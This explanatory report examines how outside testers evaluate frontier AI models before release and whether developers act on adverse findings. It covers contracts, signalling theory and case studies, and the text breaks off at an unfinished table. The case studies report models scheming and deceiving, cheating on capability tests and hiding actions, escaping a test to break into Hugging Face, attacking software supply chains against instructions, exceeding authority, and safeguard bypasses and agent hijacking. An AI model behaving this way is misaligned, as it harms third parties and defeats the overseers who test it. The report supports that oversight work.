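# External testing of AI models when developers need not act on the findings

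## What outside testers receive and what developers leave open

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, often let outside testers examine a model before its public release. An outside tester may be a nonprofit, a firm or a government body, as long as the developer does not own it. The developer gives the tester access to the model, perhaps including a copy without its safeguards, and sometimes to internal documents or staff. The tester looks for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for ways around the safeguards, then reports back. The report may contain an adverse finding, meaning a result or recommendation that counts against releasing the model as it stands. The developer then decides how to respond.

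Under most arrangements so far, the developer can release the model whatever the tester found, and it owes no one a reason. If a company can invite testers in and then ignore them, inviting them may be weak evidence that the company is careful, because a careless company could do the same. This concern comes from the economics of signalling, and how serious it is depends on what testers receive and what developers promise.

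### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, measures how well models can complete long tasks on their own. It reports a "time horizon," the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can finish at a given success rate. Apollo Research, in London, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to follow its instructions.

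Governments also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, focuses on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, models that act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. It described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

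Its position has since become less secure. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would leave for the White House. A month later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of the British institute's) and no longer published its research. It still issues guidance, and in late November it asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

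### An ordinary test, from contract to release

Testers who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it. No compensation depends on the test's result.

Testers do much of their work before they see the model. Staff at the British institute write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make. They compare this to preregistration in science, where researchers fix their methods before they collect data. They do this partly because the model often arrives shortly before release, which leaves no time to design an experiment.

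UK AISI asks for access to the version of the model that the public will use and to a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Without the helpful-only version, a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has it behind a safeguard that somebody else will get around. UK AISI also asks to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), to talk regularly with the developer's evaluation staff, and to run its tests without the developer logging them.

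Developers grant some of this access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers early snapshots of the model, selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards, and it let several organisations read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo have used those reasoning records in OpenAI evaluations ever since. Normally, though, OpenAI gives narrower access, to models it intends for the public, and goes deeper "when the evaluations necessitate it". A few developers now also admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months with some of the access employees have.

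The British institute runs its tests in tiers. The first and lightest uses automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and write-up. If the results are worrying, staff move to a second tier and spend another one to two weeks trying by hand to draw out the model's abilities and devise new attacks. The third tier can take several weeks. It includes full expert red teaming, in which specialists attack the model as an adversary would, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model. The institute described this scheme as its ideal rather than its settled practice. Running all three tiers in sequence would probably take more than a month.

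Test results also depend on how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. On the institute's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A short or low-budget test therefore tends to give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

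Scores also need interpretation. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its reasoning that it recognised an alignment test. People can reasonably disagree about what such results mean, so a developer that rejects a finding is not necessarily being careless.

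When testing ends, the tester reports to the developer, before release if there is time. The developer may repair a safeguard, dispute the result or do nothing. OpenAI regularly includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and it allows some testers to publish longer accounts of their own. The company still decides whether to release the model. UK AISI does not claim the right to make that decision, because it considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

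### Where the discretion sits

Developers had no obligation to act on the early tests. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people called this an audit, but METR objected that these were informal pilots or research collaborations. It said that all of the work was under non-disclosure, that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that "there wasn't any formal expectation it would inform deployment decisions."

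The outside tester also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and it never received the version that OpenAI released. In the system card published with the finished model, OpenAI acknowledged that this version could handle longer text and solve problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI added that judging the released model's risky abilities reliably would require further experiments, on the final version and with fine-tuning.

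Contracts have become more formal since then. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its agreements with testers, and they deal with who may say what:

- Testers may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval before anything appears.
- Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own results from those models, and the terms of the agreement itself.
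- One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, trade secrets aside, and exempts research results obtained from a version that the general public can use.

The definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots". Under a literal reading, if an early snapshot never became public, a result from it could stay confidential even after the finished model goes on sale.

Nothing in the post obliges OpenAI to act on a finding, hold a release until testing ends, or respond to the tester. The company writes that outside assessments help to "inform" its deployment decisions, but this doesn't commit it to anything. In one case, for its open-weight gpt-oss models, it recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others, but it does not present this as a standing duty. OpenAI calls the contract excerpts in the post "illustrative", so the full contracts may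 contain more, but testers are not free to publish the rest because the terms are confidential.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes the same line. It writes in its report on the subject that outside assessments complement internal processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. Its list of what makes an assessment effective includes rigorous methods, relevant expertise, suitable access and secure handling of information. Nearly all of these are requirements for the tester. The developer is to supply access, limited to "the minimum information necessary". The Forum wants recommendations that can usefully inform the release decision, but its report goes no further than that.

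Government involvement has not changed this in the United States. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit models for 30 days of testing, reportedly down from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House says this testing comes before general release, while MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a window of up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The request is voluntary, and the order expressly says it should not be read as a licensing or preclearance requirement. Thirty days is probably less than the three British tiers would take in sequence. The administration finalised the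 detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what developers were asked to do about bad results.

Developers therefore have discretion over more than the final decision. They choose whether to invite a tester, which version to provide and how long the test can last before launch. Contracts like OpenAI's also give them a say in what the public is told. The Associated Press wrote of independent evaluation firms that the companies "can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations".

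### What could tie a finding to a release

A delay obligation requires a developer to postpone a release, for a time or until it meets a condition, if testing is unfinished or produces an adverse finding. For example, under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, developers would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deployment. A delay obligation can work without any explanation from the developer, which only has to wait or fix the problem.

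Requiring a developer to respond to findings does not change the launch date. The developer must state in writing what it will do about each finding, and give reasons if it will do nothing. Depending on the rule, the response might go only to the tester or to a regulator, but it would still prevent the developer from silently ignoring a finding.

Without being asked, a developer may publish a rebuttal to a finding it rejects, and readers can then compare the two. It does not have to comment on findings it accepts. Unlike a private reply, a published rebuttal lets other experts examine the developer's reasoning.

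### Cheap and costly signals

The claim that access reveals little rests on a distinction between signals that anyone would send and signals that only some would. Michael Spence described the second kind in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. In his model, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Schooling takes less effort for productive people, so at the right wage only they choose it, and a diploma identifies them even if the schooling taught them nothing. A costly signal, in this sense, is an act that identifies one kind of actor because it is easier for that kind than for others.

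Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies the opposite case, in which a sender knows something the listener does not and can send any message without penalty. How much information the sender conveys depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree. If their interests diverge far enough, the listener does best to ignore the message. This is the standard model of cheap talk, a statement that takes almost no effort to make, whether or not it is true. A developer's declaration that it takes safety seriously is uninformative cheap talk, because careful and careless companies both want the public to believe it.

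The costs of a signal can also arise at different times. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a national leader to show resolve. The leader can incur a sunk cost, such as the cost of mobilising troops, which is immediate and doesn't depend on what happens next. Or the leader can tie their hands by making a public commitment, and lose standing at home only if they fail to follow through. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that timing and conditionality can combine in four ways. He added installment costs, which arise later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs immediately but can recover by keeping its word.

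Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They classify public commitments to test and evaluate models as tied hands. This is correct, but a developer that promises outside testing, allows it and ignores the results has kept its promise and faces no penalty. Such a commitment is evidence of care only if the penalty depends on how the model does in the test or on what the developer does next.

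Giving testers access without committing to act on their findings is closer to a sunk cost, and a small one. In experiments on how people judge signals, Quek found that low sunk costs won no more credibility than free messages, while high ones did. He was studying international politics, so the result may not carry over to AI companies. If it does, access that takes a large firm only some staff time and computing probably adds little to its credibility.

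### Two developers, one decision

In a hypothetical example, half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and observers cannot tell them apart. A developer's payoff from its public standing is 20 times the probability observers assign to its being careful, so it gets 20 if they are sure it is careful, 10 if they think both equally likely, and 0 if they are sure it is careless. Granting access subtracts 2 from its total payoff. If a developer refuses access, observers put the probability that it is careful at zero.

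If both careful and careless developers grant access, seeing a grant leaves observers' estimate of the chance that a developer is careful at one half, where it started. At that estimate, a careful developer that grants access gains 10 and loses 2, for a net of 8. Refusing would bring it 0, so it grants access. The careless developer faces the same figures and also grants access.

This result concerns what giving testers access signals about a developer, not whether testing finds faults that developers then fix. A careless company that invites testers for show still ends up with a safer model if it fixes a fault they find.

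Observers can't identify careful developers just by trusting those that grant access. If only careful developers granted it, doing so would be worth the full 20. A careless developer could then grant access too, lose 2 by doing so, and net 18 instead of 0. Increasing the loss doesn't help if it is the same for everyone, because a careless developer would accept any loss below 20 that a careful one would. To separate them, the loss from granting access must be more than 20 for a careless developer and less than 20 for a careful one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same difficulty between states. If the gain from deceiving others is large enough, an aggressive state will accept the same losses as a restrained one and wait for an opportunity to act.

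The harsh reading of refusals matters less than it may seem. Both kinds of developer still grant access as long as observers give a refuser no more than a 40 per cent chance of being careful, because a refusal is then worth at most 20 times 0.4, or 8, the same as a grant. If observers kept their estimate at one half after a refusal, refusing would be worth 10 and granting only 8, so neither kind would grant access. Observers would learn nothing in either case, because both kinds act alike.

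The most questionable assumption is that giving testers access is equally risky for careful and careless developers. A careless developer presumably has more faults for a tester to find, and so more to lose from a candid report. If testers could publish whatever they liked, access would be riskier for careless developers, and the extra harm would come later and only to companies whose models did badly, as with tied hands. A contract that requires the developer's approval before publication removes some of that difference, but not all of it. OpenAI has let METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular publish assessments of its models, and its own 2026 post repeats METR's halved estimate and Apollo's doubts about test awareness. How much of the difference remains depends on the reports that developers decline to approve, which outsiders seldom see.

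## What developers did when testers reported problems

Some adverse findings become public, often in the developer's system card on the day the model launches. Four tests between May 2025 and September 2026 have dated records complete enough to compare what the tester found with what the developer did next. In two other cases, OpenAI held back a model after its own tests, and a government order took an Anthropic model off the market.

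### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved before training was finished. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot because it tended to "scheme" and deceive, according to *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version* (Wiggers, 2025).

Anthropic had this advice before launch and made it public on 22 May 2025, when it released the model and the system card together. Fortune (2025) pointed out that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for publishing model cards late or not at all.

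In its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a fault in the snapshot Apollo tested, which too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the text a business customer places before each conversation). After Apollo's tests, Anthropic corrected the fault and trained the model further. It concluded from its own tests that the correction had also dealt with the scheming. It did not have Apollo test the finished model.

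So Apollo's advice applied to a version that was not for sale, and the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of the version that was. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and a company that has found a fault is reasonably well placed to check its own repair. But a second run would probably have been quick, since Apollo already had the test scenarios and its later test of an OpenAI model took three days. It would also have shown whether the scheming had the cause Anthropic gave.

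Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the advice, since doing so led to unflattering headlines and a careless developer would have had more reason to leave it out. But the credit is limited, because Anthropic could report at the same time that it had fixed the problem.

### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used early access to learn how the system was built. Its staff then attacked the released product and found two security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

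In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider gets the agent to follow instructions that did not come from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time.

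OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. It told the public about them on 12 September, about two months after the launch. The product was already on sale when CAISI found the flaws, so the findings could not affect the decision to release it.

OpenAI had not committed to fixing what CAISI found, but it had its own reason to do so. Even a company with no concern for the wider public would want to keep strangers out of its customers' accounts. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the interests of tester and developer agreed almost completely. The quick fix was good for users, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a finding that threatened a launch.

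Security flaws also suit this kind of cooperation unusually well. By established custom, the tester reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it and the public hears afterwards. In September 2025 the British institute, working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a post on how far that custom could apply to the safeguards on AI models. It would be harder to apply to something like the scheming in Opus 4, because repairs are harder to check. CAISI could rerun its attack after a repair, but a tendency to deceive may disappear in one set of scenarios and survive in others.

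### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, so this time both the developer and the public had the finding before general release. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" copy, the model's unedited reasoning, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it obtained hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem. METR calculated the horizon in three ways and got very different results.

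| How METR treated the cheating | Estimate of the 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The spread comes from how METR calculates the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to a day. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half, so the longest tasks matter most for a strong model. If METR counts cheating on those tasks as failure, the success rate falls early. If it counts the cheating as success, the rate barely falls within the range of the tests, and METR has to extrapolate.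 Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the middle interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures from its independent test robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. From these it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It also judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets danger thresholds and matching safeguards.

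OpenAI released the model, and METR had not advised against it. METR found some reassurance in the bad behaviour because the cheating was fairly easy to see, and because OpenAI had caught and shared internal incidents in which the model concealed what it had done. METR reasoned that a company able to detect these faults would probably detect worse ones. It said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

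This reading is reasonable, but it leaves the finding hard to use in a release decision. If a rule had held back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring and failed under either alternative. AISI, the British institute, has had the same problem. It reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

The cheating affected more than test scores. That same month, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test escaped it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later built a new test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

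Delaying Sol's public release would not have prevented the break-in, though, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the break-in.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's report. METR said it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

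### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, it said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, which it now considered sufficient. It also called Astra "our most aligned model to date", meaning the most likely to stay within the limits people set for it. The post did not mention a test by the British institute that had produced evidence to the contrary.

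OpenAI had the result of UK AISI's test before the rollout began on 3 September, because it published a summary in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. UK AISI based the test on recent incidents in which models attacked real open-source software. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. UK AISI wanted to know whether Astra would stay inside the exercise. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk.

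In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions such as a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets by tampering with software they depend on. Some of these attacks involved deceiving the people who maintained the software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra still took malicious actions outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

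The institute published its own report on 28 September. With the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5, which went through a smaller set of tests, did so in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The 29.2 per cent and the 12 per cent must come from different runs or be counted differently, because Astra can't have completed attacks in more runs than it misbehaved in.

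The system card's summary described the behaviour on launch day but gave no figure for Sol, the model Astra replaced. The public learned only 25 days later that Astra did worse than Sol on this test. It is unclear from the published dates whether OpenAI knew of the comparison before the rollout.

OpenAI's case for Astra relied heavily on comparisons with Sol. In OpenAI's own version of the Hugging Face scenario, Astra never went after the forbidden targets. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. The institute's test ranked the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests.

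Both rankings could be right. OpenAI had built the lessons of the Hugging Face incident into its safety work, and a model may improve most in situations like those its developer already worries about. The institute's headline figure counts completed attacks, so a less capable model could also score lower partly because its attempts failed. Astra behaved better than the two older models in one respect, since it often asked for permission and they never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

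The institute considered the test's main limitation to be that Astra often suspected its surroundings were fake. If Astra attacked only when it was right about that, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. The institute concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt a similar attack outside a simulation.

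OpenAI could have made a reasonable case for releasing Astra, because the public version has the classifiers that the institute turned off and clearer instructions almost eliminated the behaviour. It did not make that case where it reported the finding. That part of the card lists what the institute found and the limitations of the test, but not what OpenAI changed as a result. OpenAI did write that it was "confident in still deploying" Astra, but in a separate section on how well its monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and it based that confidence on its overall alignment tests.

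OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was less careful than the card, introducing "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding criticised the announcement for leaving out the independent findings that undercut this claim. Six days after launch, OpenAI amended the card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

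Apollo also tested Astra. OpenAI gave it three days with a near-final version, including two with access to the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated. Apollo said that, because of this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

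Outside testing continued after the launch and produced some of the most striking results. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had expected the network to remain secure for much longer.

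Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) noted many caveats: the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The NCSC responded by advising British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. GPT-6 Astra had been in use for almost three months by then, so that advice went to the people who might have to defend against such models.

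### The release that OpenAI shelved

On the day UK AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The decision followed internal tests in which the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communication with users.

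The faults seem to have come with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explained that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to choose between making it persistent and keeping it within limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and train those versions to behave correctly.

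The complaint about GPT-6.1 resembles the British finding about GPT-6. Both models sometimes exceeded their authority while pursuing a task, yet OpenAI released GPT-6 and shelved GPT-6.1. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI judged each model against the one before it, using its own tests. By that standard, GPT-6 was better than Sol, and GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6. This is a guess, because Jain did not say publicly what standard a model had to meet. If it is correct, an outside test on which GPT-6 did worse than Sol either carried too little weight to change the decision or came too late to affect it.

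OpenAI gave up an October launch just before its annual developer conference. Shelving a nearly finished product costs far more than giving a tester access, so the decision is better evidence of care than any of the access described so far. But OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had intruded on government websites, and it had just paused training of its most capable models after a different model got around restrictions on its internet access. In those circumstances, even a company worried only about its reputation might have shelved a model known to deceive its testers.

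### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

One outside finding led to a model's removal from the market, although the testers had no power to remove it themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. The American government learned of their report and placed both models under export controls on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

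The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Steptoe warned other firms that they could likewise lose access to an AI model they relied on, without notice and for an indefinite time.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration. It believed the bypass had only got through requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic blocks as a safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which stopped the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely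 strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

This account comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the order, which has an interest in describing the bypass as trivial. Even so, it makes the order's effect unusually clear. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but it withdrew its product for 19 days and accepted a safeguard that annoyed its customers. It's hard to believe that it would have withdrawn the product voluntarily.

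If Anthropic is right, the episode also shows how crude such an intervention can be, because the government removed a model from the market over something that older models already on sale could do. Anthropic responded by drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale would reflect how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, but it did not promise to wait for the government's verdict before releasing the models.

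### What the developer would have done anyway

Outsiders can seldom tell how much a tester's finding mattered. They can see that a company repaired a flaw or released a model, but they rarely know what it would have done if the tester had found nothing. ChatGPT Agent is the easiest case to judge, because the flaws CAISI found were new and OpenAI repaired them soon after learning of them. Anthropic might have made the same correction to Claude Opus 4 without Apollo. OpenAI has published nothing that ties a particular safeguard in GPT-6 Astra to the British result. It attributed its new monitoring of the public model to its experience of using Astra internally.

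Even when a tester's finding causes a repair, the repair may be weak evidence that the developer is careful. Suppose again that observers think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 95 per cent of careful developers and 90 per cent of careless ones would repair a flaw that exposes their customers' accounts, then seeing the repair raises the probability that the developer is careful only from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

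Shelving a model could be much more informative. If 30 per cent of careful developers would shelve a nearly finished model after bad internal tests, and only 5 per cent of careless ones would, the probability that a developer who does so is careful rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. If public anger over recent incidents would lead 20 per cent of careless developers to do the same, the probability is only 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they illustrate how much the conclusions we can draw from the GPT-6.1 decision depend on its circumstances.

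The public record is also a skewed sample. Outsiders would see only a launch whether a company buried a tester's warning or postponed an unannounced launch because of it, so they can't tell from the public cases which happens more often.

A developer that wanted credit for listening to testers could make its decisions easier to check. Before a test began, it could record with the tester its planned release date and the results that would lead it to delay the release. This would preregister its decision, much as UK AISI preregisters its tests.

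## OpenAI's written answers to reviewers of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. An appendix to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the recommendations from outside reviewers that OpenAI adopted and three that it rejected, with a reason for each rejection. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but it is the closest thing in AI so far to the duty to respond that some other fields already impose.

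### A release that OpenAI could not take back

Both models are open-weight, meaning OpenAI published their weights (trained parameters) for anyone to download, run and alter. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

OpenAI can't add safeguards to the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded, or revoke access to them. It could repair ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic could shut off Claude Fable 5, because each company ran its own product. A tester who finds a problem in gpt-oss a week after release can warn the public and influence the next model, but it is too late to fix the one already released.

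OpenAI postponed the launch partly because released weights can't be withdrawn. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a release planned for the following week would wait for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post quoted by Gizmodo. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The delay lasted roughly three weeks. OpenAI decided both to delay and when to end the delay, and METR's account of its review doesn't connect the review to the delay.

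### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away, so tests of the models as released would miss much of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simulated such an attack. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

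The team wanted to help find out whether such an attacker could push the model to "High" capability, the level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in this area only weeks earlier.

OpenAI concluded that the altered models stayed below High. It relied heavily on a comparison with o3, an earlier model that it had also placed below High, so if it was wrong about o3, it may well have been wrong about gpt-oss too. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 percentage points lower than o3 on professional-level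 hacking challenges, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network unaided.

The team also compared gpt-oss with open models that other companies had already released, and found that it added little to what those could do in biology. That comparison doesn't depend on where OpenAI sets its High threshold. But Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on it alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

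### The terms of the review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review its method but not to repeat the experiments. OpenAI later explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do that, so it was more productive for outsiders to check the methods and evidence. That is reasonable, but it meant the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's own experiments.

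The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the team had altered in the same way. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' advice. One advantage of this timing was that the reviewers could comment while OpenAI could still change its plans.

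OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to be about additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. They also had to relate to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited advice on mitigations (measures to reduce the danger).

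The limit of 14 business days probably ruled out the most direct test of High capability in biology, which is about what novices can do with a model's help. That test would give novices a laboratory task, some with the model and some without it, and it would be hard to design, run and analyse in that time. OpenAI's biology tests were all written questions.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers could argue that OpenAI's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, but the terms included no way for them to recommend against the release itself.

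### Counting the recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It wrote that OpenAI had reported adopting nine, but METR's table adds up to eight.

| Subject of METR's recommendations | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
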